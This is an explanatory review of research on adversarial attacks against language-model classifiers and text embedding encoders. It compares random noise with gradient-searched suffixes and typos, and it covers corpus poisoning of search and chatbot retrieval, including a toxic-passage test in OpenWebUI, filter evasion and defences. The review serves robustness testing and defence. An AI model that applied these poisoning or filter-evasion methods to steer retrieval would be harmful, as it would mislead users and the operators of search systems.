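In practice, a few tokens may be so harmful that one is enough. Redrawing would then do better than the table suggests, since it only has to hit one such token. Trained classifiers provide some evidence on this.

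### Random suffixes against a gradient search

Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024), in *Effects of Scale on Language Model Robustness*, ran both kinds of search on Pythia language models. They replaced each model's output layer with a two-class one, then fine-tuned the model on one of six tasks, such as detecting spam or judging whether an IMDB film review is positive. The fine-tuned models have between 7.6 million and 11.6 billion parameters.

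Both methods add ten tokens after the text without changing the original words. Howe and colleagues assume that this doesn't change the correct answer, and they checked a sample by hand. An error is therefore more clearly a model failure than when a test overwrites part of the text. They measure the attack success rate, which is the share of correctly classified texts that the model misclassifies with the added tokens.

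The RandomToken baseline draws all ten tokens uniformly from the vocabulary and runs the model. If the answer is still right, it discards all ten and draws again, up to 1,280 times. The gradient method, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), starts from an arbitrary suffix. In each round, it uses HotFlip-style gradients to find 256 promising replacements per position, tries 128 single-token changes drawn from these, and keeps the best one for the next round.

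Howe and colleagues gave GCG ten rounds on three tasks (IMDB, spam and a password check) and two rounds on the other three. Ten rounds take about as much computation as the random baseline's 1,280 draws. By the rule of thumb in their appendix, running the model takes 2 operations per parameter and token, and computing the gradient afterwards takes another 4. A GCG round therefore takes 262 operations per parameter and token (6 for the gradient and its run, plus 256 for the 128 trials), while a random draw takes 2. Ten rounds come to 2,620, and 1,280 random draws come to 2,560. On the tasks with two rounds, the random baseline had nearly five times as much computation as GCG.

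With ten rounds on IMDB, GCG fooled the smallest model on almost every review and the largest on fewer than 20 percent. Larger models usually resisted random suffixes better too, although both trends had many exceptions. On the spam task, for example, GCG did better against a model with 6.7 billion parameters than against one with 124 million.

GCG differs from RandomToken in that it uses the gradient and also builds on its best suffix so far, while RandomToken discards every suffix it tries. When GCG succeeds more often with the same amount of computation, part of its advantage may come from keeping improvements. A third method that changed one random suffix token at a time and kept the improvements would separate the two effects. Using the most damaging of 50 random tokens would serve a similar purpose in the GPT-2 experiment.

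Large numbers of draws can turn a tiny failure rate into a high success rate. If each random suffix fools the model on a given text with probability q, the chance that at least one of n suffixes does so is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If each randomly edited version of a message independently has a q = 0.001 chance of being misclassified, an attacker who can submit n = 1,280 versions has a 72 percent chance of getting at least one through. A noise test with one draw per text would measure an accuracy loss of only a tenth of a percentage point, and a tester would probably call the model robust.

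The calculation assumes that all texts are equally vulnerable. If instead 1 percent of the texts fail on one draw in ten and the rest never fail, the average failure rate is still 0.001, but 1,280 draws break only that 1 percent. Telling these two cases apart takes repeated draws on each text, which is a good reason to record the failure rate for every text separately.

The way success grows with effort contains the same information. Howe and colleagues fit the odds of success, the success rate ρ divided by the failure rate, as a power of the computation κ:

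ρ / (1 − ρ) = c · κᵃ

If all texts had the same small q, doubling the number of random suffixes would at first double the odds of success, so the exponent a would be close to 1. A lower exponent suggests that a few vulnerable texts fail early and the rest are much harder to break. For random suffixes on spam and IMDB, the exponent generally fell as models grew, so extra suffixes helped an attacker less. On a task that asks which of two words is longer, the exponent typically rose with model size.

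### Random search on BERT classifiers

*Don't Search for a Search Method* tests a random search that keeps changes that help the attack. It attacks two BERT classifiers, which are more similar to today's text encoders than GPT-2 or Pythia are. One classifies film reviews. The other classifies sentence pairs from the SNLI dataset by whether the first sentence supports the second, contradicts it or does neither.

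The simplest method visits the words in random order, draws one replacement for each and keeps it if it moves the classifier towards a wrong answer. It stops when the classifier makes a mistake or it has tried every word. A second version goes through the words repeatedly and may change the same word again. Both are attacks because they keep only the edits that move the classifier towards a wrong answer. The paper has no version that keeps every edit regardless of its effect. The comparison method, greedy search, tests the allowed replacements at all positions before each edit and makes the most harmful one.

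All three choose from the 50 nearest neighbours of each word in a separate set of word vectors. The loose and strict limits remove neighbours that are not similar enough or have a different part of speech. The table gives the success rates on film reviews.

| Limits on replacements | One random pass | Repeated random passes | Greedy search |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.3% | 98.7% | 100% |
| Loose | 33.6% | 63.9% | 84.6% |
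| Strict | 11.5% | 17.3% | 20.6% |

With no limit on edits, repeated random passes succeeded nearly as often as greedy search and ran the classifier only 16 times per review, compared with 1,112 times for greedy search. However, the random method changed 37.5 percent of the words on average, while greedy search changed 9.2 percent. An attacker who could change only one word in ten could use most of the greedy results but few of the random ones. Success rates reported without the number of edits therefore understate the advantage of greedy search.

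The strict limits narrow the gap between optimised and random edits because they permit so few edits. They require a cosine similarity of at least 0.9 between a word and its replacement. Words in the table have an average of only 0.72 neighbours that close, or about 2.6 among words that have any. A few random tries therefore cover nearly all the permitted edits, and no search method can do much better. *Don't Search for a Search Method* concludes that such constraints are too strict for meaningful research on attacks of this kind. Random edits can also approximate the worst case for a tester when the permitted edits are few enough to enumerate, though trying them all is then just as easy.

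The loose limits probably best represent an attacker who wants to keep the text readable but still has a real choice of edits. Under these limits, random search did much worse than greedy search on film reviews. The gap was smaller on the sentence pairs, which are shorter, with random search at 84.5 percent and greedy search at 89.1 percent.

Some of the results show how much the choice of position matters, which the GPT-2 experiment did not test. In unconstrained attacks on film reviews, one method visited the words in random order, tried every neighbour of each word as a replacement and kept the most harmful. It succeeded on 99.6 percent of reviews and changed 20.2 percent of the words. Visiting the words in order of importance, measured by how much the classifier's output changed when an unknown token replaced each one, lowered this to 16.6 percent. Greedy search, which chooses positions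 and replacements together, changed 9.2 percent, less than half as many as random order. The GPT-2 attack picked positions at random, so it could have missed a similar advantage.

Even a rule that doesn't look for the most harmful word can beat a random choice. Always taking the farthest of the 50 neighbours, in one pass, raised the success rate without limits from 68.3 to 78.3 percent, while always taking the closest lowered it to 55.5 percent. A random draw mixes large and small changes of meaning, so part of an attack's gain may come from making larger ones.

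### Training on random edits

Random edits do not seem to expose the same weaknesses as chosen ones, because training on them barely protected a news classifier against HotFlip. Ebrahimi and colleagues found that HotFlip succeeded on 98.2 percent of articles without special training, 95.6 percent after training on random character edits, and 69.3 percent after training on HotFlip's own edits. Training on HotFlip's edits also lowered the error rate on clean articles from 8.3 to 7.7 percent, while training on random edits raised it to 8.6 percent.

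Training on random suffixes helped somewhat more in Howe and colleagues' experiments. It cut GCG's success rate against small models from above 95 percent to below 75 percent, but large models gained less. Howe and colleagues suspect that small models learn from random suffixes to cope with unexpected tokens at the end of a text, and that large models already do this and need stronger attacks to learn from. Training with GCG itself cut its success rate on several tasks from above 90 percent to below 20 percent within five rounds.

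## What can attacks on embeddings do that random noise cannot?

The attacks on GPT-2, Pythia and the BERT classifiers were designed to raise a loss or cause a wrong answer. Someone attacking an encoder may instead want to move a text's embedding to a chosen point, which random noise has almost no chance of doing.

### Three objectives

Let f(x) be the encoder's vector for a text x. An untargeted attack looks for the permitted edit x′ whose vector is least similar to the clean one:

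minimise cos(f(x′), f(x))

A targeted attack picks some other text t and moves the vector towards it:

maximise cos(f(x′), f(t))

In search, an attacker can also write a new passage p and try to place it near many queries q₁, …, qₙ at once:

maximise [f(q₁) · f(p) + … + f(qₙ) · f(p)] / n

Every term contains f(p), so the expression equals m · f(p), where m is the average of the query vectors. The attacker computes m once and runs a targeted attack on it.

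Geometry limits what one passage can do. If the query vectors have length 1 and two different queries have an average cosine similarity of s, no passage can have an average similarity to the n queries above

√((1 + (n − 1)s) / n)

The limit is 0.71 for 100 queries about one subject (s = 0.5) and 0.1 for 100 unrelated queries (s = 0). A single passage can therefore match queries on a narrow topic much better than queries on a broad one. An attacker who can insert several passages usually groups queries with similar vectors and writes one passage for each group.

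A noise test measures only the untargeted objective, and only its average.

### How close does noise get to a target?

As in the linear model, random directions are usually close to perpendicular. In 768 dimensions, the cosine between two of them averages zero, with a standard deviation of about 0.036. If noise moves a text's vector by 0.5 in a random direction, the text's similarity to an unrelated target typically changes by about 0.02, and is as likely to fall as to rise. Even among 8.8 million random vectors, the closest one to a given query would have a cosine of only about 0.19 with it.

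Some encoders spread their embeddings less evenly than this. *GASLITEing the Retrieval* (Ben-Tov and Sharif, 2024) compared 50 search queries with unrelated toxic statements. The average cosine similarity was 0.02 for MiniLM and 0.00 for a version of MPNet, roughly as the calculation predicts, but 0.17 for Arctic, 0.40 for GTR-T5 and 0.69 for E5.

The difference matters when testers judge noise tests by cosine similarity. On E5, replacing texts with unrelated ones could still give a mean similarity very close to 0.7, the default minimum in ValidMind's stability test.

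High similarity between unrelated texts does not help a noisy text reach a target, because the competing passages have high similarities too. A search engine ranks passages by their relative scores, and random noise rarely raises a passage's score much relative to the others.

### One or two chosen characters

CLIP's text encoder places captions in the same space as images. *Robustness in Both Domains* measures what an attacker can do to this encoder by inserting, deleting or substituting a few characters.

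Changing a single character can change the meaning of a caption. An unrestricted attack turned "bear" into "beer" and "stop" into "shop", and the vector moved, as it should when the meaning changes. For most of its experiments, the paper therefore forbids edits that create new English words. Its program accepts an edit only if the new sentence contains fewer dictionary words than the old one, which allows "!rizzly bear" but not "beer". Some real words missing from the dictionary, such as "grads", still get through.

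For testing, the paper uses Charmer, a slower and more thorough attack than the one it uses for training. Charmer tries every position in the caption, keeps the 20 most promising, and then tries every character in the alphabet at each. With an alphabet of 100 characters, a 50-character caption would need about 2,100 trials for each character changed.

The robust encoder starts as a copy of the original. Training adjusts the copy f to make this sum over all training captions x as small as possible:

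Σ max |f₀(x) − f(x′)|²

Here f₀ is the original encoder, which stays fixed, and the maximum is over the permitted edits x′. The copy learns to give a misspelt caption the same vector that f₀ gives the correct caption. This needs no labels, and it keeps the vectors close enough to their old positions for the copy to still work with CLIP's images. In the paper, training ran for 30 passes over 80,000 captions, with one character changed per caption. To approximate the maximum, the training attack tried 50 positions and 50 characters.

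The table gives the average cosine similarity between clean captions from the image collection MS-COCO and their attacked versions. The attack was untargeted and could not create new English words.

| Characters changed | Standard encoder | Robust encoder |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.56 | 0.87 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.73 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 0.13 | 0.49 |

The standard encoder loses two thirds of the similarity to two wrong characters, in sentences that a person can still read easily.

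### What a random typo would have missed

The same paper tests classification on AG-News, a set of news articles in four categories. CLIP compares each article's vector with the vectors of four pictures, one for each category, and picks the closest. Both rows below use the same kind of image encoder, trained to resist attacks on images. In this test, the attacker may create new words.

| Text encoder | Accuracy on clean text | Accuracy with one character attacked |
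|---|---|---|
| Standard | 78.7% | 44.5% |
| Robust | 78.0% | 63.2% |

The paper's introduction rounds the last figure to 63.3. The standard encoder looks slightly better on clean articles, and a gap of almost 19 points appears only under the attack.

The paper's tables report accuracy on clean and attacked articles but not on randomly edited ones, so the share of this damage that random edits would have caused is uncertain and could be very small. Charmer flipped the answer on 34.2 percent of all articles. If these are the only articles that a one-character edit can flip, and one in 50 possible edits in each does so, a random typo would lower accuracy by about 0.7 points. A tester would probably conclude that single typos hardly matter.

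The paper also compares random and chosen edits more directly, though by how far the vector moves instead of by accuracy. For 100 AG-News articles, it tried every possible one-character edit and recorded the largest movement. It then ran its training attack with 1 to 50 tries per step, where one try is the same as a random edit. The more tries the attack had, the closer it came to that maximum.

With a larger budget of four chosen characters, the attack reduced the standard encoder's accuracy to nearly zero, which noise can hardly do at any strength. Even if noise destroyed every word, the classifier would be guessing among four categories and would still be right about a quarter of the time. To make it misclassify almost every article, the edits have to move each vector towards a wrong category.

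Random edits were more useful for training than for testing. Training with an attack that tried only one random edit raised accuracy under Charmer from 44.5 to 54.4 percent, more than half of the gain from 50 tries. Random edits had helped the HotFlip news classifier much less, perhaps because HotFlip could change up to a tenth of an article's characters. A random edit is more likely to resemble the one an attack would choose when only one character can change.

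### Moving a query towards a chosen text

*Robustness in Both Domains* also runs targeted attacks on image search. It edits 1,000 caption queries to bring their vectors closer to the vector of an unrelated sentence, such as "This is an image of a pyramid". The scores are averages over three target sentences. Recall at 1 is the share of queries for which the right image comes first.

| Characters changed | Standard encoder, recall at 1 | Robust encoder, recall at 1 |
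|---|---|---|
| 0 | 49.1% | 48.7% |
| 1 | 37.3% | 45.1% |
| 2 | 30.7% | 40.2% |

Changing two characters lowered recall at 5 from 73.8 to 52.8 percent for the standard encoder and from 73.7 to 65.1 percent for the robust one.

These scores show serious harm, but they are weak evidence that the attacker controlled the result. Recall falls when the right image drops out of the results, which an untargeted attack would also cause. A direct test of the targeted objective would count how often a picture of a pyramid appeared, which may well be rare when the attacker can change only two characters.

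An attacker who can choose every token gets much closer to a target. Another experiment in the paper started from random tokens and used gradients to search for a text whose vector matched that of a hidden caption. Over 100 captions, the average cosine reached 0.89 for the standard encoder and 0.95 for the robust one. The robust encoder, which better resisted small edits, was therefore easier to steer when the attacker could write freely. The search also recovered more of the caption's own words from the robust encoder, 46 percent against 34, so this is not purely a weakness. Still, the result means that a good score on the untargeted objective is weak evidence of how an encoder will do on the targeted one.

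### One passage for many queries

Attackers can usually add any passage they like to a search engine's index, because many search systems index public pages, forum posts or shared files. This is known as corpus poisoning, and it does not require editing anyone else's query or document.

In *Poisoning Retrieval Corpora by Injecting Adversarial Passages*, Zhong, Huang and colleagues (2023) showed that one passage could be retrieved for queries the attacker had never seen. They started with an ordinary 50-token passage and modified it over 5,000 rounds. In each round, they picked a position at random, used HotFlip's formula to shortlist 100 replacement tokens, and kept the one that brought the passage closest to a batch of training queries. They inserted the resulting passages into Natural Questions, a collection of 2.7 million Wikipedia passages. The table gives the share of new queries for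 which at least one inserted passage ranked in the top 20.

| Encoder | 1 passage | 10 passages | 50 passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 84.2% | 98.1% | 99.4% |
| Contriever, fine-tuned for search | 0.5% | 52.5% | 80.9% |
| ANCE | 1.0% | 14.7% | 34.3% |
| DPR | 0.0% | 3.8% | 18.8% |

With 500 passages, the attack succeeded on at least half of the queries for every encoder. It failed completely against BM25, the keyword method, where the search produced passages such as "what" repeated 50 times.

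Contriever now looks unrepresentative. It ranks passages by dot product, which grows with the length of the passage's vector, so an attacker can raise a passage's score for many queries at once by lengthening its vector. Ben-Tov and Sharif found dot-product encoders more vulnerable in general and Contriever exceptionally so. In their tests, optimisation raised the average dot product between a query and the attacker's passage from 0.46 to 3.45.

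### A stronger search, with controls

Ben-Tov and Sharif built a stronger attack, GASLITE, and tested it on nine encoders. Each of its passages begins with a fixed message, such as a toxic statement, followed by 100 tokens that the attack can choose. In each of 100 rounds, it picks 20 positions and tries 128 candidate tokens at each, for a total of about 256,000 candidate passages. The attack also uses random replacement to make its gradients more reliable, by averaging them over 50 copies of the text that each have one random token changed.

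GASLITE also discards any list of tokens that fails the round-trip test, because the attacker inserts text. Zhong and colleagues' attack omits this check. Ben-Tov and Sharif say this is the main reason it did worse on some encoders than copying the query into the passage.

They ran three versions of the task on MS MARCO, with its 8.8 million passages, and counted how often an inserted passage reached the top ten:

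- **One known query, one passage.** GASLITE took first place for every one of the 50 queries on all nine encoders. The message alone never reached the top ten. Copying the query into the passage worked for between 31 and 96 percent of the queries, depending on the encoder.
- **One subject, ten passages.** The attacker had half of the real queries about a subject such as Harry Potter, and the test used the other half. On average over eight subjects, GASLITE succeeded on more than half of the unseen queries for six of the nine encoders. Copying queries failed except on Contriever.
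- **All subjects, 100 passages.** The attacker had 25,000 queries on every kind of topic. GASLITE succeeded on 5 to 20 percent of new queries for most encoders, while the message alone and copied queries never succeeded.

The falling success rates match the geometric limit, since the more varied the queries are, the less similar any one passage can be to all of them. Ben-Tov and Sharif also simulated an ideal attack that places vectors exactly at the average of each group of queries. On single subjects, GASLITE achieved most of the ideal attack's success.

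Chance alone would almost never produce these results. If someone adds ten ordinary passages to 8.8 million similar ones, each has a 10 in 8.8 million chance of being in the top ten for a given query, so at least one of them should appear there for about one query in 88,000. Although the measures differ, optimisation matters far more here, where the attacker has a specific target, than it did in the attack on GPT-2.

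The message alone is a fair control for ordinary text, but it is not a matched random control because it lacks the extra 100 tokens. A closer match would be the message plus 100 random tokens. These tokens would probably not help, because they are unrelated to the query, but they might change the vector's length on dot-product encoders.

A product-search experiment by Ben-Tov and Sharif has a better control. They invented a phone brand and wrote an advertisement boasting that the phone deletes its owner's most important photos. Ten plain copies of the advertisement never reached the top ten results for questions about buying a phone, even though the text was on topic. Ten optimised versions reached the top ten for 76.2 percent of unseen questions, about as often as the collection's roughly 115,000 passages mentioning the iPhone.

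The passages also worked in OpenWebUI, a chat program that searches a user's files and splits documents into chunks before encoding them. Ben-Tov and Sharif mixed ten passages made for MS MARCO into the text of the Harry Potter books and asked 20 questions. The program retrieved at least one of the passages for 65 percent of the questions, compared with 5 percent when they used the message alone. The chatbot's answers were negative about Harry Potter in 35 percent of cases, and in none with the message alone.

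### Which encoders are easiest to steer?

Among encoders that use cosine similarity, Ben-Tov and Sharif found that those with unevenly spread vectors tended to be easier to attack. E5, which gives even unrelated texts similar vectors, was consistently more vulnerable than MiniLM. They suggest that an attacker needs more passages to cover queries that are more widely spread. Their evidence is a correlation across a handful of encoders that also differ in training and design, so it does not establish that uneven spread causes the vulnerability.

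Larger and newer encoders are also vulnerable. GASLITE reached the top ten for every known query on three of them, including Qwen3-Embedding, which is built on a language model. *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers* (2026) inserted 10 or 50 passages into collections of millions and found that attack success varied substantially between encoders, datasets and budgets.

### Does the attacker need the model?

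GASLITE needs the encoder's weights, but this doesn't confine it to the laboratory, because many search systems run on public encoders that an attacker can download. Ben-Tov and Sharif counted more than 300 million downloads of the small MiniLM encoder by February 2025, and it is the default in OpenWebUI.

The reply is stronger for companies that keep their encoder secret. An attacker could build passages for a public encoder and hope they also work on the secret one. Zhong and colleagues tried this, and the passages worked on fewer than 0.5 percent of queries when the two encoders were similar and on none when they came from different families. Passages of scrambled tokens seem to exploit quirks of the encoder they were made for.

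Some more recent attacks weaken this protection because they don't need gradients, only the ability to submit texts and read the resulting vectors. In *TROPT*, Ben-Tov and Sharif (2026) successfully attacked OpenAI's commercial embedding model with one such method, taken from attacks on chatbots. They also note that researchers who attack search systems have mostly used older, weaker methods to search for adversarial text, so published success rates may understate what attackers can do.

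The other way is to write fluent text. *VerTox* (Huang, Datla and colleagues, 2026) trained small language models to write false documents that rank highly. Each model received a query and the current top document. Training rewarded it for scoring highly on one public encoder and for contradicting that document's facts, and penalised it for copying the query. *VerTox* reports near-perfect success on five other ranking models not used in training, including a commercial one from Cohere.

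"Success" there means outranking the lowest-ranked relevant document, which is fairly easy. The comparison includes a random control that replaces 30 percent of a genuine document's tokens. This control may succeed quite often, since it keeps most of a highly relevant text. Ranking first is harder, because a damaged copy will usually score below its original. Huang and colleagues report that their documents ranked first significantly more often than those of the token-replacement methods. The random control also cannot insert a chosen falsehood.

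Fluent documents probably transfer better because all these models learn to give on-topic text high scores. Ranking a passage of scrambled tokens first is plainly an encoder error. This is less clear for a fluent false answer, because an encoder measures similarity of meaning, not truth, and a well-written false answer is similar in meaning to the question. Keeping such answers out of first place is partly the responsibility of whoever decides which sources to trust.

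### Does the text give the attack away?

Optimised passages often look absurd. One that Zhong and colleagues made for basketball questions contains "bracelet rookie russell arbitration outrageous bull mega litter bulls". By using GPT-2 to score how predictable each passage was, they could separate such text from genuine passages almost perfectly.

Attackers can adapt to get past that filter. Ben-Tov and Sharif set a similar filter just loose enough to accept every genuine passage, and it blocked GASLITE's ordinary output. They then added GPT-2's score to the attack's objective to steer the search toward more natural text. This version kept most of its success against E5 after filtering. So did two simpler versions, one that cut the added text from 100 tokens to ten and one that used only tokens GPT-2 rated as likely.

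Limiting the length of the vectors has worked better as a defence. Zhong and colleagues capped the length of every passage's vector, which cut their attack's success on Contriever from 99.4 to 0.6 percent and lowered normal search accuracy from 56.7 to 53.4 percent. Ben-Tov and Sharif tried to evade a filter that removed overlong vectors and succeeded for only 9.6 percent of queries. But the defence has no effect on encoders that use cosine similarity, which ignores length, and the GASLITE attack succeeded on those encoders too.

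An operator needs several defences together against text that is fluent from the start. *SilentRetrieval* (2026) tested a filter for unnatural text, a detector for unusual vectors, a second model that reads query and passage together, and limits on how much one passage can influence the final answer. The simple filters were not enough on their own, and combining checks on the search with checks on the answer gave the best protection.

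A filter for unnatural text would probably reject many passages with a large share of random tokens, so a noise test that includes those passages measures the encoder on inputs that never reach the index. An operator should run the filter first and test the encoder on the passages that remain.

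## Do encoders that withstand noise also withstand attacks?

A company choosing between ten encoders may only need to know which one an attack would damage least. Random noise could understate the damage to all ten and still rank them correctly.

### Comparing two rankings

To check this, a tester scores every encoder on the same texts under random edits. The tester then runs one strong attack against each encoder separately, always with the same edit budget and the same number of trial texts. If no models tie, the Spearman correlation between the two rankings is

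ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks.

*How Perturbations Propagate* reports the losses needed to calculate ρ, the rank correlation between noise and attack, for its six language models. With 30 percent of the tokens replaced, the squared differences in rank add up to 48, so ρ is 1 − 288/210, or −0.37. With 5 percent replaced, the models rank in the same order under noise and attack, so ρ is 1.

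Neither figure is good evidence. With six models, a correlation at least as far from zero as −0.37 occurs by chance about half the time. The perfect agreement at 5 percent may reflect how well the models predict clean text. The smallest GPT-2 had a loss of 4.81 under light noise, but its loss on clean text was already 3.92. A model that predicts clean text well can therefore score better under both noise and attack without being more robust. Ranking the models by the rise in loss, or by the share of the clean score they keep, removes most of this effect.

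Testing more encoders would help, because ρ has to reach about 0.7 with nine encoders before chance becomes an unlikely explanation, but only about 0.45 with 20. Encoders that share a tokeniser or a pretrained base also tend to fail in similar ways, so nine encoders from three families provide less evidence than nine unrelated ones.

Tao and colleagues report noise scores for nine text encoders, and Ben-Tov and Sharif report attack results for nine, but simply correlating the two sets would not answer the question. The noise scores measure how much worse an encoder performs when its input contains errors, while the attack results measure how often an inserted passage reaches the top of a search. A low correlation could come from this difference in goals, so it would not show that noise is a poor guide to attacks that use the same kind of edit.

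### Scores too close to rank

A noise test cannot reliably rank encoders that all get nearly the same score. Under 10 percent word dropout, the nine encoders in Tao and colleagues' study kept between 87 and 89 percent of their STS-B scores, and a different set of sentence pairs might well change their order.

When encoders' noise scores are close together, measurement error also makes the correlation between noise scores and attack scores look weaker than it is. If a share s of the variation in noise scores reflects lasting differences between the encoders and the rest is measurement error, the measured correlation is roughly √s times the true one. With s = 0.25, a true correlation of 0.8 would be measured as 0.4.

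An attack can also be too strong to rank encoders. GASLITE took first place for every known query on all nine encoders tested, so that experiment does not show which encoders are more robust. Testers can reduce the attack's budget until some encoders resist it, or record how many edits each encoder withstands.

### Examples made for another model

Running a strong attack on every encoder takes a lot of computation. It takes less to attack one model and test the others on the same altered texts. These texts contain the most harmful edits the attack could find for the first model, but the edits may be fairly ordinary for another model.

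The earlier example of a 20-token text shows how much this matters. Single replacements lower the similarity by 0.03 on average, and the worst one lowers it by 0.078. Suppose the damage that a replacement does to encoder A has a correlation r with the damage it does to encoder B. If both are normally distributed, the worst edit for A does an expected damage to B of

0.03 + r × 0.048

With r = 0.5, this is 0.054. With r = 0, it is 0.03, the same as for a random edit, even though B's own worst edit may be as bad as A's.

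If a tester attacks one encoder and reuses the adversarial examples on others, the resulting ranking partly measures how similar each encoder is to the first. The attacked encoder will usually rank last, and the one least like it may look the safest. In an extreme case, passages that Zhong and colleagues made for one encoder almost never worked on another.

Reused examples are useful for estimating the risk from an attacker who cannot query the encoder and has to prepare the text on a public one. But to find out which encoder is hardest to attack, the tester has to run the attack separately on each.

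### Training on random splits

Training experiments can also help answer the question, because they compare versions of the same model. If training on noise also protects against attacks, the two kinds of robustness are connected. Earlier results were mixed. Training on random character edits barely helped a news classifier against HotFlip, but it gave CLIP's text encoder more than half the protection that training on a real attack did.

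The most favourable evidence comes from *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness*, which adds noise by varying how the tokeniser splits the text, without changing any characters. For example, "revolution" is normally one token, but the vocabulary may also allow "re", "v", "ol", "ution". Since the text is the same, the right answer is too, so every additional error is a failure of the model.

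The main experiment fine-tuned Llama-1b on questions about the letters in words, such as which of four words ends in "o". The training set had 10,000 questions, and in the simplest version each appeared with ten random splits. The parameter α sets the average number of splits per original token, so at α = 0.1 about one token in ten gets an extra split.

The attack is a greedy search. At each step, it tries every alternative split that introduces two new tokens and keeps the one that most favours a wrong answer over the right one. It stops when no alternative improves on the current split.

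After fine-tuning on normal splits, Llama-1b answered 94.0 percent of the questions correctly. Random splits lowered its accuracy to 64.2 percent, and the attack lowered it to 6.1 percent. Fine-tuning on random splits drawn evenly from the whole text, a method called UNIFORM-K, prevented most of the damage from the attack, and the model still answered 69.6 percent correctly.

The same result shows that testing with random splits alone can miss a weakness to attacks. At α = 1, the UNIFORM-K model gained 2.8 points of accuracy under random splits. Models trained with this method scored between 93.8 and 96.2 percent on normal splits, so the attack still lowered accuracy by about 25 points.

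### Noise-trained models that failed

Tiny-LLM, a smaller model with 50 million parameters, did much worse. It learned CUTE, a set of spelling tasks that includes deleting a letter from a word and checking whether a word contains a given letter. The table shows its accuracy under two versions of the attack, one starting from the normal split and the other from a random split. The noise here comes from StochasTok, which repeatedly picks a token and divides it in two.

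| α in pretraining | α in fine-tuning | Normal split | Attack from normal split | Attack from random split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 62% | 7% | 2% |
| 0 | 0.1 | 66% | 14% | 7% |
| 0 | 1 | 71% | 39% | 33% |
| 0.5 | 0 | 79% | 21% | 9% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 87% | 68% | 65% |

When fine-tuning alone included light noise, the attack reduced accuracy from 66 to 14 percent, or to 7 percent when it began from a random split. Heavier noise helped a great deal, so the amount of exposure matters as well as the kind.

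The model in the fourth row is the most relevant to text encoders. It was pretrained with plenty of noise and fine-tuned with none, and the attack lowered its accuracy from 79 to 9 percent. BERT-based encoders are trained similarly, so there is little reason to expect the random tokens in their pretraining to protect them much.

In every row, the value in the last column is lower than the one before it, so the attack from the normal split did not find the worst case. A model may look moderately robust under one attack only because that attack searched poorly.

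### Whether the noise covers the attack

Training methods can also score similarly under noise but differently under attack. At α = 0.5, random splits lowered Llama-1b's score by 0.5 points after StochasTok training and by 0.6 points after UNIFORM-K training. Under attack, the methods that sample splits more evenly did better than StochasTok at the same number of splits.

StochasTok picks some splits more often than others and cannot reach some at all, which could explain this. For example, it divides tokens in two at each step, so it cannot split "revolution" into "re", "vol" and "ution" unless "revol" or "volution" is also in the vocabulary.

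A follow-up experiment with ten fine-tuned models corrected one flaw at a time to separate their effects. Widening the range of reachable splits made the models more robust, but only when the attack could introduce four new tokens per step or started from a random split. Making the choice more even within the same range had no significant effect. Under the basic attack, all the methods did equally well. This does not fit easily with the main experiment, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

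If the result holds for typos, the variety of errors in the training text should matter more than how often each one occurs. An encoder trained only on letter substitutions, however many, might still be vulnerable to an attacker who inserts spaces.

There is weak evidence that training on splits also helps with ordinary typos. Without any splits at test time, Tiny-LLM correctly answered 29 percent of questions containing keyboard errors after normal pretraining and 41 percent after pretraining at α = 0.5. On questions written like web searches, its accuracy fell from 35 to 24 percent. These percentages are consistent with groups of 41 and 37 questions, so the differences would be five more correct answers on the questions with keyboard errors and four fewer on those written like web searches.

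*Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness* also offers a theoretical explanation. For a transformer with one layer, it derives an upper limit on how far the output can move when k tokens change, which grows with √k and with the size of the model's weights. However, the proof assumes that each change replaces one token with another in the same position, while a split also shifts every later token. As supporting evidence, the paper reports that models trained on random splits gave more similar internal vectors to different splits of common words. This result is an average over 50 random splits, so it doesn't show how the models handle the worst split, which is the one an attacker would look for.

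Most alternative splits would also fail the round-trip test, so the attack is a threat only where someone can submit token IDs directly. The results are good evidence about how noise training relates to attacks in general, but they do not measure how well an encoder would withstand misspellings chosen by an attacker.

### Choosing the worst typo during training

In *Small Data, Big Noise*, Cohen, Simai and Shaham (2026) take the opposite approach and train on deliberately harmful changes to improve performance under noise. They fine-tuned BERT and DeBERTa, a later, similar model, as classifiers with small training sets. They adjusted only a small part of each network's weights, which takes fewer computing resources than adjusting them all.

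Their basic method works on the embedding rows. For each training text, it computes the gradient g of the loss, moves every number in the rows a small step ε in the direction that raises the loss, and trains on the result:

e′ = e + ε · sign(g)

Training with ε = 0.0001 covers a small region around each clean text. Cohen and colleagues plotted the vectors of edited sentences and found that most word edits stayed near the clean sentence, while many character edits landed far from it.

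Retokenisation explains the difference. In their example, "Reactivate" is one token, but swapping two letters splits it into "react", "via" and "te", whose embedding rows lie far from the original token's. Changing a capital usually has a much smaller effect because the word often stays a single token.

The plot compresses hundreds of dimensions into two, so it should not be taken too literally. BERT uses 768 numbers per token, so a step of 0.0001 in each moves a row by less than 0.003 in total. That is almost certainly far less than the distance between two words, so most word replacements also leave the region that training covers. The plot does show that broken words tend to end up farther away than whole ones.

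To cover broken words, Cohen and colleagues added a second method, SDBN-h. It picks one of seven kinds of edit at random, such as deleting, doubling or swapping letters, and applies it at every position in the text in turn. A sentence of 60 characters gives about 60 candidates. From this list, the method chooses the text z with the largest value of

g · (E(z) − E(x))

where E(x) and E(z) are the embedding rows of the clean and edited texts. This is HotFlip's estimate of how much the loss would rise. Part of each training batch uses these chosen typos and the rest uses the small steps in the embedding rows.

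The table shows DeBERTa's accuracy on BLESS, a task about how two words are related in meaning, after training on 1,000 clean examples. NEFTune, the random alternative, adds undirected noise to the embedding rows.

| Training | Clean | Letter deleted | Letters swapped | Letter doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 89.8% | 60.7% | 56.8% | 68.5% |
| Random noise in rows (NEFTune) | 89.1% | 61.2% | 57.2% | 69.4% |
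| Harmful steps in rows | 89.8% | 60.8% | 57.2% | 68.7% |
| Harmful steps and chosen typos | 89.6% | 65.1% | 62.8% | 72.5% |

Training with adversarial or random perturbations to the embeddings barely improved accuracy on text with typos. Training with adversarially chosen typos raised that accuracy by 4 to 6 points over standard training, with almost no loss of accuracy on clean text.

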